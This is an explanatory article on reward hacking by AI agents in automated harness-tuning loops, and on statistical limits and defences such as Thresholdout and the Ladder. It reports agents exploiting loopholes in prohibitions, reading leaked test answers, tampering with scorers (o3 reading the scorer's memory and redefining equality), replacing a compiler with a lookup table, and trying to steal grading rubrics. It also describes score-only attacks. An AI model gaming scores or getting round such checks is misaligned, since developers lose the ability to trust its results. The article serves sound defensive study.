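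An instruction can fail even when an agent doesn't openly defy it. In one run, GLM-5.2 noted that the prompt forbade it to read the folder's contents but not to run the programs inside, and it had already run two of them. After a warning about an information leak, Claude Opus 5 decided that it could use the method in the reference solution and that only the answer in the test file was off limits. In a run without a warning, the same model read the tests, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. A person who reads that report can discount the result, but a tuning loop that uses only the score keeps the version anyway.

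The agents opened the files more often on harder tasks. In half of the runs where an agent opened them under the general warning, it first did so in the first quarter of the run. An agent that reads the answer at the start has little left to do honestly, so checking only its final steps would miss when this happened.

Instructions had less effect in *BaitBench* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that comes closer to a tuning loop. The agent repeatedly edits a prediction program, runs a fixed evaluator on a public test set and is supposed to keep edits that improve the score. The data contain a planted shortcut. In one task, each user has many rows and a hidden offset that the other columns cannot predict. The same users appear in the training and public test sets, so a program can recover the offset by averaging the user's training values. This fails on a hidden test set of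 new users. In another task, nearly identical rows appear in both sets. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so no program can legitimately beat 50%.

Seven agents each attempted 180 variants, half of them with an added rule warning against leakage, duplicates and overlapping users. Two LLM judges classified 60.2% of runs as reward hacking without the rule and 54.0% with it. Most of the difference came from GPT-5.4, which fell from 62.2% to 37.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 73.9% to 65.0%, while four models showed no significant change. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. Prasad and colleagues also asked agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it. Among runs that logged at least one experiment, the reward hacking rate was 55.6% without this step and 56.3% with it.

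These rates are not directly comparable with those for the planted folder. The judges counted a run as reward hacking if the final program relied on the shortcut or lost its advantage on the hidden test set, even if the agent had reached it by ordinary optimisation. Averaging past values for a known user is good practice when the same users will return, so an agent could do it without seeing it as cheating. The measure of awareness could also include agents that did not see the shortcut as cheating. Another LLM judge found that six of the seven agents recognised the shortcut in at least 88% of the runs that both judges had classified as hacking. But DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its runs and questioned its validity in only 1.1%.

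The experiment gives clearer evidence on whether agents look at the labels. The public test file contained them, and the instructions in both conditions told agents to treat them as off limits. On the coin-flip task, agents still often read the labels and used them to compare candidate programs. The judges left this out of the headline rate unless the final program contained the leak, which is partly why their rate for that task was only 16.3%.

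Prohibitions do have some effect. The same researchers ran a small trial on PostTrainBench, where an agent trains a small language model to do well on a benchmark. The original prompt forbids several cheats, including training on the test data, and none of four runs cheated. After the researchers deleted four of these rules, four out of five runs cheated, and one small model reached 99.4% after two hours of work. The runs used different models and time limits, so the comparison is rough.

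The experiments suggest that a specific prohibition works better than a general appeal, so one is worth including in any proposer's prompt. But it can't be relied on, because VeRO's proposer had a specific prohibition and looked anyway, and two of the five models in the terminal tests still opened a folder that the prompt had named.

### Low cheating rates in long loops

Some of the newest models cheat much less, but others still cheat often. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* covers tests by the AI security company Gray Swan across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a reward hacking rate of 0.8%, the lowest of all the models, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had a rate of 4.1%. In the same tests, xAI's Grok 4.7 had a rate of 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher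 Scores*.

If the target agent keeps looking at the answers this rarely, leaked answers hardly affect its score. At the help desk, an agent that copies the label on 4.1% of messages gains 1.2 points, and one that copies it on 0.8% gains 0.2 points. Both gains are well below the sampling error of 4.6 points for 100 messages. An agent that copied the label on 60% of messages would gain 18 points. A developer who wants a single measurement of a fixed agent therefore benefits directly from a more honest model.

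The proposer is a different matter, because one look can expose every answer in the file. If each step of the loop gives the proposer an independent chance $p$ of opening the answers, the probability that it does so at least once in $n$ steps is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 0.8%, this probability is 55% after 100 steps and 99.97% after 1,000. With $p$ at 4.1%, it is 98% after 100 steps. Once the proposer has seen the answers, it can use them in later edits for as long as they stay in its context or notes. Gray Swan makes the same general point about ordinary work, where "a rate that looks small still adds up to frequent dishonest actions".

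These figures assume that every step offers a temptation like those in Gray Swan's scenarios, which is probably too pessimistic for most steps. They also assume that an average over 25 scenarios applies to each one. A model that cheated 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also average 0.8%. A tuning loop repeats much the same situation thousands of times, so its rate could be close to zero or far above the average, and the developer can't tell which from the published number.

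Cheating rates for the same model vary widely between tests. Roth and colleagues also ran four of their models on two other benchmarks. On one, where the tests contradict the task description, the models cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks, and on the other they cheated at most 2% of the time. GLM-5.2 cheated most often of the four in the planted-folder tests and least often on the impossible tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which printed test answers in VeRO's experiment, had an exploit rate of 0% in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a set of multi-step tasks with opportunities to skip checks or tamper with scoring functions. These two results are compatible because *Reward Hacking Benchmark* counts exploits on a fixed set of tasks, while VeRO's experiment records what happened in a long session with the test data at hand.

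A tuning loop can also change the rate. Published figures are for a model with a standard prompt, but the loop rewrites the prompt and keeps whatever scores best. Suppose most versions of the help-desk agent open the spreadsheet on 1% of messages, but one version's wording happens to make the agent open it on half of them. That version gains 15 points, more than the nine points the best of 20 equal versions gained by luck in the earlier example. The loop will therefore probably select it and build later edits on it.

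Liu and colleagues saw similar growth while training model weights. In their audit of fixed models, the small Qwen3.5-9B exploited the open version history and network much less than the larger model did. They also trained a 9B model on coding tasks with the version histories still open. It searched the history beyond the starting point in about 5% of its attempts at step 10 and 99% by step 200. These searches added 0.30 to the average reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Searching became common despite the low initial rate because each successful search made the next one more likely.

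Harness tuning lacks the gradient that drove this growth and usually takes far fewer steps, so the rate may rise more slowly or in jumps. The damage is also easier to undo. Liu and colleagues point out that a model that has learned to retrieve answers needs retraining, whereas a developer can return a harness to an earlier version. To do so, the developer has to know which edit led the model to look up answers, and a harmless-looking line such as "check all available records" is easy to miss.

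## What happens when the optimiser can see, or work out, the scoring function?

An optimiser can find a weakness in the scoring function by reading the scoring code, or by making changes and watching the scores. One example is the help-desk rule that passes a reply naming all four queues. Copied answers stop working on new cases, but this kind of weakness can still be exploited, so a test set scored by the same function won't reveal it.

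Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model to answer medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The judge checked each answer against a rubric for that question, which the model in training did not see. A panel of three stronger models applied the same rubrics but had no influence on the training. On 300 held-out questions in each subject, the judge's score rose sharply, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. In medicine, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the rubric points that the judge newly credited early in training, and 65% of those it newly credited by the end. The experiment changed model weights, but a developer who tuned a harness against the same judge would be exposed to the same judging errors.

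### Proxy score and true reward

The proxy score $P(H) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal D}\,\hat r(x,H)$ is the average verdict that the scoring function would give a harness $H$ on new cases. Subtracting the true reward $S(H)$, the agent's real performance on those cases, leaves the scoring error, $B(H) = P(H) - S(H)$. When the optimiser replaces $H$ with $H'$, the proxy score changes by

$$P(H') - P(H) = \big(S(H') - S(H)\big) + \big(B(H') - B(H)\big).$$

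The proxy score therefore rises while the true reward falls whenever the scoring error grows by more than the true reward drops.

Suppose the help desk's code marks a reply as right if it contains the correct queue's name. A reply that lists all four queues is marked right but leaves the message unsorted, so its true reward is zero. Out of 100 new messages, the first version of the agent is confident about 60 and gets 55 right. It is unsure about the other 40 and gets 15 right.

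| Version of the agent | Proxy score (%) | True reward (%) | Scoring error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Better rule for mixed messages | 74 | 74 | 0 |
| Lists all queues when unsure | 95 | 55 | 40 |
| Lists all queues every time | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The version that lists all queues when unsure loses 15 points of true reward, but its scoring error grows by 40 points, so its proxy score rises by 25. The loop therefore selects it over the better rule, and it also scores higher on a test set of fresh messages.

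Adding a constant to every score is harmless, as in Wahi's example, because $B(H') - B(H)$ is then zero. Multiplying every score by the same positive number is also harmless. Other distortions can make the loop choose the worse version even when they rank individual replies correctly. Suppose true scores lie between 0 and 1, and the scoring function returns their squares. A version whose replies all have a true score of 0.5 gets an average of 0.25. A version with true scores of 0.9 on half its replies and 0 on the rest gets 0.405, so the loop keeps it even though its true average is only 0.45.

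Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They found that this condition is very hard to meet, because both averages are linear in the agent's behaviour. If the agent gives output $i$ more or less often by a small amount $v_i$, the averages change by

$$\sum_i v_i\,\hat r_i \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_i v_i\, r_i, \qquad \text{with } \sum_i v_i = 0.$$

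Adding a constant to every $\hat r_i$ doesn't affect how much a shift changes the proxy average, because the $v_i$ sum to zero. Some small shift raises the proxy average and lowers the true average, unless the proxy is a positive multiple of the true reward plus a constant, or one of the two is constant.

The result is weaker for a finite set of behaviours. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates and corrects a second theorem by Skalse and colleagues, which states that, under a mild condition, any finite set of behaviours has an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. Prompts of limited length form a finite set, so a safe but imperfect scoring function for the help desk exists in principle. The theorem gives no reason to think that the company's function is one. The first theorem also does not predict trouble in any particular loop. Jarmak (2026) notes in *Engineering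 Reliable Coding Agents* that it does not establish how much optimisation it takes to expose a disagreement between the proxy and the true reward, and an agent with few permissions and a small search budget may never reach one.

### Three scoring failures in commercial use

Wahi's field report describes three ways in which a faulty scoring function misled a tuning loop. In the first, the contract-review preamble of stock terms raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% without making the agent better at finding defects. The judge compared each explanation too literally with a human reviewer's. In one case the agent and the reviewer both flagged a revenue target in a services agreement. The agent objected that the contractor did not control the outcome, and the reviewer objected that the target belonged in another type of contract. The judge failed the agent because its explanation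 lacked a standard phrase. Adding such phrases was easier than finding defects more precisely, and it raised the score more.

The proposer learned this without reading the judge's instructions. In Wahi's design, one model reads the failed cases with their verdicts and writes a diagnosis. The proposer drafts an edit from that diagnosis without seeing the evaluation code. Wahi found nothing in the record of earlier edits that pointed to the judge's preference. The verdicts were apparently enough to reveal it, so hiding a rubric does not stop an optimiser from learning what it rewards.

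Part of the 57-point rise may be legitimate. If the judge failed sound explanations because of their wording, the starting rate was too low, and the preamble may have led the judge to pass some of them. The size of the rise is also uncertain, because the two rates may cover different numbers of explanations. If both come from one of Wahi's compliance sets, which have fewer than 20 cases each, 23.1% must be 3 out of 13, and no count out of 13 gives 80.0%.

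One way to check a gain of this kind is to use a different judge. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) tuned prompts for legal questions against either a lenient or a strict judge, with four models answering. The choice of judge affected the tuned prompts. Those tuned for the lenient judge carried over to the strict one better than the reverse, and sometimes beat prompts tuned directly for the strict judge. Some of what an optimiser learns from one judge is therefore useful with another. But agreement between two judges does not prove quality, since both may favour long answers or familiar phrases.

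The second failure came from code that reads the judge's output. The agent being tuned was itself an LLM judge that rated software from 1 to 5, and it was scored by the average distance between its ratings and the reference ratings. In an early prototype, the proposer replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder, so the judge wrote prose that contained no ratings. The program that collected the ratings silently recorded every missing one as a 3. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the selection rule promoted the broken prompt, and only a human audit caught it.

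A judge that always answers 3 has an average error of 0.92, the average distance of the reference ratings from 3. The original judge did worse because it gave too many 4s and 5s. Any prompt that produces no ratings would also get 0.92, because missing ratings default to 3. It would get roughly the same error on new software, so held-out cases would not have revealed the problem. Scoring a constant answer before tuning would have shown that the original judge was worse than a fixed guess. Nothing suggests that the proposer knew about the default value. The placeholder looks like an abbreviation of text it meant to keep, and the selection rule turned that mistake into an exploit by favouring the lower error.

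A brittle scoring script can also cause a good change to be rejected, because a crash can give a sound version a score of 0%. Another edit made an agent return a list of findings instead of a single object. The findings were correct, but the scoring script crashed on the list.

In the third failure, the reference data were wrong. A program converted reviewers' feedback into labels by searching the records for specific text. When that text was missing, it labelled the clause compliant, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses but was labelled compliant. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the judge followed the label and counted the report as a false alarm. To fix the supposed mistake, the proposer deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which raised the score but made the agent worse.

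A few wrong labels can be enough to make an agent delete a correct rule. Suppose the rule decides $n$ cases in the set and $m$ of them have the wrong label. Keeping the rule earns $n-m$ points, and deleting it earns $m$ points if the agent then gives the opposite answer on all $n$ cases. Deletion scores higher when more than half of those labels are wrong, and under Wahi's policy of keeping changes that leave the score level, exactly half is enough. If only one case tests a rule, one wrong label can lead the agent to delete it. Held-out cases from the same faulty program would have the same errors, so they could also make the deletion look like a gain.

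Wahi came across these failures while working on other goals, with models from a single family. The failures show how a scoring error can steer a loop, but not how often this happens.

### Public scores and private tasks

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), an ICLR workshop paper, reports rates of reward hacking. The optimiser was a coding agent that repeatedly edited a program, ran a public evaluation and built on the best results in a tree search. The researchers ran it for 100 steps with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, three times on each task. A private evaluation, which never influenced the search, measured whether the program had really improved.

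The first set of tasks was 43 GPU kernels, small programs that perform one operation, such as normalisation, on a graphics processor. The public score was the kernel's speed on its own, and the private score was the speed of training a whole model with that kernel inside it. The second set was ten hard algorithm problems, such as scheduling and packing. The public score covered some of the test instances, and the private score covered the full hidden suite. A run counted as reward hacking if it improved the public score but not the private one.

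Across all configurations, 73.8% of the kernel runs and 46.8% of the algorithm runs met this definition. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate on kernels without any countermeasure (84.0%) and the lowest on algorithms (33.3%), so neither rate is a fixed property of the model.

On the algorithm problems, the public and private scores measure the same thing on different instances, so the gap between them is mostly case error. On the kernels, the private score measures something different from the public score, so it can reveal scoring errors that new cases under the public score would miss. Exploits of these errors include switching off the calculation of gradients, which a kernel needs in training, and writing code that is fast only for a few input shapes.

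The kernel rate probably overstates deliberate or harmful hacking. If a kernel takes 2% of the training time and becomes twice as fast, the whole training run speeds up by about 1%. Ordinary variation between runs could hide a gain that small, and the definition would then count a real improvement as a hack. The definition also counts any kernel whose private evaluation fails, even though the cause may be a bug rather than an exploit.

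Longer searches widened the gap on the kernels, from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. The abstract calls these figures the rate of reward hacking, but the results section describes them as the share of tasks with a public gain minus the share with a private gain. That difference is smaller than the hacking rate whenever some tasks improve only on the private score, which may be why 57.8% is lower than the other kernel figures.

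Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the model could detect its own reward hacking. In a self-critique step, it read the history of its edits and scores and judged whether the search was exploiting the benchmark. Any warning went into the prompts for later edits but did not change the score. The researchers ran this critique at random after 10%, 15% or 20% of the steps, or whenever the public score reached a new best. The table shows the percentage of runs that counted as reward hacking.

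| Self-critique step | GPU kernels | Algorithm problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | 44.1 |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6 | 39.8 |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9 | 53.6 |
| After each new best score | 59.1 | 64.8 |

On kernels, two of the four settings lowered the rate by 17 to 19 points. With 387 runs per configuration, that is more than chance would normally produce, unless runs on the same kernel tend to succeed or fail together. However, there is no obvious reason why criticism after 15% of steps should help when criticism after 10% or 20% does not. The setting that worked best on kernels also had the worst result on algorithms, so a developer could not have known in advance which to choose. Adding criticism also leaves the incentive to hack unchanged, because the search still keeps whatever scores best.

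### When the agent has the specification and the tests

The same four researchers later wrote *SpecBench*, which reprints the workshop paper as an earlier version of the work but uses new tasks. Coding agents build 30 complete systems, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel, using a written specification and visible tests that check one feature at a time. Hidden tests combine the features but require nothing beyond the specification. For a database, for example, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and the hidden tests do both in one query.

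Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but results on hidden tests varied widely. The largest gaps between visible and hidden results grew with the size of the system, by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in lines of code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. In one database, the agent wrote a separate piece of code for each feature. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the pieces could not share information. Failures like this were much more common than deliberate exploits.

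The clearest exploit came from a task to build a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a computer can run. One agent ran the test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. Its "compiler" looked up each program and printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search discarded it in favour of the table.

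### When the scoring code is visible

The vocabulary exploit needed only trial and error, but some exploits depend on details of the scoring code. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives several examples, mostly from OpenAI's older o3 model. When asked to write a fast GPU program, o3 wrote one that searched the scorer's memory for the correct result, which the scorer had already calculated, and returned it. The program also stopped the scorer from measuring its running time. In another run, o3 redefined equality so that any comparison with the right answer came out true. If a scoring function runs in the same process as the target agent, a proposer could write such a patch into the harness once and raise the score on every case.

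METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a set of mostly software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 reward hacked in every run. METR suggests that o3 may have hacked more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given o3 the idea. But METR also notes that the RE-Bench tasks may be harder and that the two sets used different agent software.

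METR also used different detection methods on the two benchmarks. On RE-Bench, it examined unusually high scores and then read every run in the three groups of tasks where it had found cheating. On HCAST, it relied on another model to flag suspicious runs, and acknowledges that it may have missed some. The ratio is therefore weak evidence about the effect of visibility.

A capable agent may look for the scoring code even when it is hidden. According to MIRI, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark, and that some of its methods aimed to steal the grading rubric from the testing software. GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests.

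### Is a visible scoring function just a clear specification?

Developers have a sensible reason to show the scoring function, because an agent can't meet requirements that nobody has told it about. This argument holds when every output that passes is one the developer would accept and the agent cannot interfere with the scoring. For example, if the check on a sorting program confirms that the result is in order and contains exactly the original items, an agent that reads the check learns only what the task is. In some mathematical searches the score is itself the goal, although even there *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) had to rule out perfect scores that came from a weak test suite.

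Most scoring functions accept some outputs that the developer would reject. Jarmak's own benchmark for coding agents briefly scored recall, the share of relevant material that an agent returned. An agent could have earned a perfect 1.0 by returning the entire code repository. Jarmak withdrew the score the next day and replaced it with F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of returned material that is relevant:

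$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

If 5 files out of 1,000 are relevant, returning all 1,000 gives a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.005, so the F1 is only about 0.01. Jarmak points out that the new score closes this loophole but leaves others open, such as trimming the output to suit the evaluator.

*SpecBench* tested how far it helps to make the visible tests more complete, and so closer to a specification. Adding visible tests that combine features cut the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9, so the agent was evidently able to build the system but had lacked the feedback it needed. The same change widened the gap by 25 points on the C compiler task and made little difference on several others.

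Even a large test suite can omit a whole requirement. A C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 built under continuous human supervision passes an established suite of more than 900 test programs. On *SpecBench*, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, although nobody had tuned it on either. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs. The established suite checks that correct programs run correctly, but not that incorrect ones produce an error.

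A better judge does not fix an incomplete rubric either. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their training with a much stronger judge, which agreed with the panel on about 92% of rubric points, the judge's score moved closely with the panel's. But when strong judges compared the trained model with the original without the rubric, they preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant.

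For the help desk, the specification is the routing policy, including the rule that each message goes to exactly one queue. The company can show the proposer all of it. The proposer also needs to know the output format that the scoring code expects, because a correct reply in the wrong format may score zero. From the rest of the code, the proposer would mainly learn where the scoring departs from the policy.

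## How much does a score alone give away?

Suppose the help-desk company hides the labels and scoring code from the proposer and tells it only what percentage of the 100 messages each version got right. That percentage still depends on the labels, so each evaluation reveals some information about them. With enough evaluations, an optimiser could work out every label. It could raise the score much sooner, without being certain of any label.

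### Recovering the whole key

An optimiser that sees a pass or fail for every message can recover the 200-bit key in three evaluations, as in the earlier example. If it sees only the aggregate score, each evaluation gives it at most $\log_2 101 \approx 6.66$ bits. Thirty scores give slightly less than 200 bits, so no method can guarantee recovering the key in fewer than 31 evaluations.

Practical methods need more evaluations. If the optimiser writes all its guesses in advance, most of them will score close to 25%. A predictable score carries less information, here about 4.2 bits, so the minimum rises to about 48 evaluations. A simpler method starts from a harness that sends everything to billing and changes the queue for one message at a time. If sending the first message to technical faults raises the score, that is the right queue. If the score falls, billing was right. If the score stays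 the same, one more evaluation decides between the other two queues. This takes at most 201 evaluations, and about 151 on average when the four queues are equally common.

Recovering the answers from scores alone is the same puzzle as a version of the board game Mastermind in which the player learns only how many positions are right. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) traces the mathematics back to 1960. For $n$ yes/no answers, the best strategy needs a number of evaluations proportional to $n/\log n$, so it needs fewer evaluations per case as the set grows.

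### Raising the score without the key

An optimiser doesn't need the key to inflate its score. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on the public leaderboards of machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit lists of answers and see only their scores. For a set of yes/no questions it has four steps:

1. Write $k$ answer sheets at random.
2. Submit each one and note its score.
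3. Discard every sheet that scored below 50%.
4. Answer each question by a majority vote of the remaining sheets.

A slightly stronger version keeps the poor sheets but flips all their answers, so a sheet that scored 45% becomes one that scores 55%. With 100 questions, a random sheet lands on average about four points away from 50%, so after flipping the average sheet scores 54%. A majority vote of 20 such sheets scores about 64%, compared with about 60% if the poor sheets are discarded instead. On 100 new questions, both methods would score 50% on average, because every answer came from a coin toss.

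Simply choosing the best of the 20 sheets would give about 59%. The difference widens with more evaluations, because the gain from voting is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}},$$

while the gain from picking the best sheet grows only with the square root of $\ln k$. After 100 evaluations, the vote scores about 79% and the best sheet about 62%.

A proposer can carry out this attack without reading any of the cases. Instead of random answer sheets, it can write arbitrary rules, such as choosing a queue by whether the message has an odd number of letters, and have the final harness take a vote among the rules that scored well. No sensible proposer would do this deliberately, but a loop that accumulates many small edits, each kept because the score rose by a point or two, works in a similar way.

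More answer options make the attack harder. Feldman and colleagues showed that with $m$ options the largest possible gain is about $\sqrt{k/(mn)}$, up to logarithmic factors, as long as $k$ is below roughly $n/m$. For the same gain, an optimiser therefore needs about twice as many evaluations with four queues as with yes/no questions. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (Acharya and Suresh, 2019) gives a fast method that reaches this limit. With this method, an optimiser plans every evaluation in advance and uses the scores only to write the final answers, so preventing it from reacting to each score would not remove the risk.

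These results assume an optimiser that starts by guessing, but a real agent already gets most cases right. Feldman and colleagues suggest counting only the hard cases as $n$ and only the plausible answers as $m$. Suppose the help-desk agent handles 60 messages correctly and can narrow each of the other 40 to two queues, one of them right. Guessing between the two would give it a score of 80%. Twenty rounds of the voting attack on those 40 messages would get about 29 right instead of 20, raising the measured score to about 89%, but the agent would handle new customer messages no better than before.

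Large test sets with many labels are much safer. Feldman and colleagues' best attack on ImageNet, a benchmark with 50,000 test images and 1,000 labels, started from a good model and concentrated on the model's two most likely labels for each image. After 5,000 evaluations, it had overfitted by about 3%.

### A limit on the worst case

An optimiser can respond only to what it has seen, so we can bound the damage. Suppose it receives $k$ aggregate scores on $n$ cases and no other information about them. Each score has $n+1$ possible values, so there are at most $(n+1)^k$ possible score histories. If the proposer's random choices are fixed in advance, each history leads to exactly one final harness, so one could in principle list every possible final harness before collecting the cases.

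For any one harness on that list, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured score exceeds the proxy score by $\varepsilon$ or more:

$$\Pr\big[\hat S(H) - P(H) \ge \varepsilon\big] \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

The chance that this happens to at least one harness on the list is at most $(n+1)^k$ times as large. Setting that total equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

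$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{k\ln(n+1) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is no larger than this bound. With 1,000 cases, 20 scores and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 27 points. With 100 cases it is 69 points, which is too large to be useful. The argument uses a theorem from Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, and it works for any kind of feedback if you replace $(n+1)^k$ with the number of possible histories. The table compares several kinds of feedback for 20 evaluations on 1,000 cases, with $\delta = 0.05$.

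| What the optimiser learns from each evaluation | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because all 20 versions exist beforehand | 5.5 |
| Whether the version beat the best so far | 9.2 |
| The score, rounded to a whole percentage | 22 |
| The exact score | 27 |
| A pass or fail for each case | No useful limit |

The bound is pessimistic. On 1,000 yes/no questions, 20 rounds of the voting attack gain only about 4.5 points. But it covers only the case error, so an optimiser that exploits a weak judge can gain more than the bound in the table. The bound also fails if the proposer learns about the cases in some other way, such as from a log file.

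### Thresholdout and the Ladder

A developer can also put an algorithm between the optimiser and the held-out cases that releases as little as possible. Dwork and colleagues proposed one called Thresholdout. In the terms used here, the proposer works freely with the search set, and Thresholdout controls access to the held-out set:

1. The developer sets a threshold, such as four points, an amount of random noise, and a budget.
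2. When the optimiser submits a version, the algorithm scores it on both sets.
3. If the two scores differ by less than the threshold, with some noise added, the algorithm returns the search-set score. The optimiser learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the held-out score with noise added and takes one unit off the budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the algorithm stops answering.

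Dwork and colleagues tested the idea with 10,000 variables and labels set by coin toss, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The simulated analyst chose variables that correlated with the labels in both the training set and an ordinary held-out set of 10,000 cases. A classifier built from 500 such variables appeared to be over 63% accurate on both sets. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about four points of 50%. In a second test, where 20 variables carried real information, the analyst still found a good classifier when using Thresholdout.

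Their theorem covers $m$ submitted versions and a budget $B$. With a probability of at least $1-\beta$, every answer is within $\tau$ of the truth for as long as fewer than $B$ versions have overfitted the search set by more than $\tau/2$. The required number of held-out cases is of the order of

$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\cdot\min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\,\ln\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau}}\right\}.$$

Since $m$ appears only inside logarithms, the optimiser can submit a great many versions if few of them overfit. But the theorem's constants are so large that, for 100 versions, a budget of 10, answers within 10 points and $\beta = 0.05$, it requires about 14 million held-out cases. Dwork and colleagues say they did not intend these settings for direct use, and their own experiment used looser ones. At the help desk, the budget would also run out quickly, because a proposer that studies the search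 cases will often score better on them than on held-out ones.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder needs no search set. It keeps a running best score and a step size $\eta$. When a new version beats the best by more than $\eta$, the Ladder releases its score, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$, and this becomes the new best. Otherwise it repeats the old best, so the optimiser never learns how far a weaker version fell short. The best score can rise by at least $\eta$ only about $1/\eta$ times, so most histories of released scores consist largely of repeats, which leaves far fewer possible histories to count.

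The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best score so far. With the right step size, the error is of the order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. For 1,000 cases and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 31 points after 20 evaluations, slightly worse than the simple count gives for exact scores. After 1,000 evaluations it is still only about 36 points, whereas the bound from the simple count exceeds 100 points after 290.

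Blum and Hardt also give a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size, releasing a new score only if the improvement is larger than its standard error. Suppose a help-desk edit corrects six messages and breaks two. The improvement of four points exceeds its standard error of 2.8, so the Ladder reports it. If an edit corrects five and breaks three, the gain of two points is below the standard error, so the Ladder repeats the old score. In a simulated attack on 4,000 labels, this version's reported score stayed close to the truth, while an ordinary leaderboard's became strongly biased. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a contest on the competition platform Kaggle and got almost the same rankings as the original leaderboard.

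Later work found weaknesses in the Ladder. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attacker who builds a model one variable at a time, using each released jump in the score to choose the next variable. The resulting model overfits strongly even when none of the variables is related to the answers. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) adapts the voting attack so that it keeps receiving feedback, and shows that random noise with a standard deviation of $3/\sqrt n$ mostly neutralises the attack. That is under five points on 4,000 cases, but on the help desk's 100 cases it would be 30 points, which would hide almost any real improvement.

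According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), entrants can also defeat the Ladder by opening a new account for every submission, because each account has its own running best. A developer who restarts a tuning loop many times on the same cases, resetting the best score each time, would lose the Ladder's protection in the same way. The paper also calculates that guaranteeing an error of 0.01 would take about a million cases, and raises the question of whether a developer with that many would do better to train on them.

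### Why public benchmarks held up

Researchers have reused public test sets for years without such protection, and this has done much less damage than the worst case. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Later models, which researchers had tuned for longer against the old sets, lost the least, which is the opposite of what overfitting would cause. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set, and the models kept nearly the same order. Recht and colleagues attribute the drops to slightly harder images in the new sets.

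Kaggle competitions provide a broader test. Entrants see their scores on a public part of the test data, while a private part decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared public and private scores in 120 competitions. Even among the best submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the effect was usually less than one percentage point of accuracy.

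The exceptions matter for agent developers. Roelofs and colleagues set aside three competitions as outliers for accuracy, and two of them had very little independent data. One had about 4,000 cases from only seven people, and the other had a public test set of 90 cases, about the size of the help desk's whole collection. The public sets in the four busiest competitions had about 3,000 to 530,000 cases.

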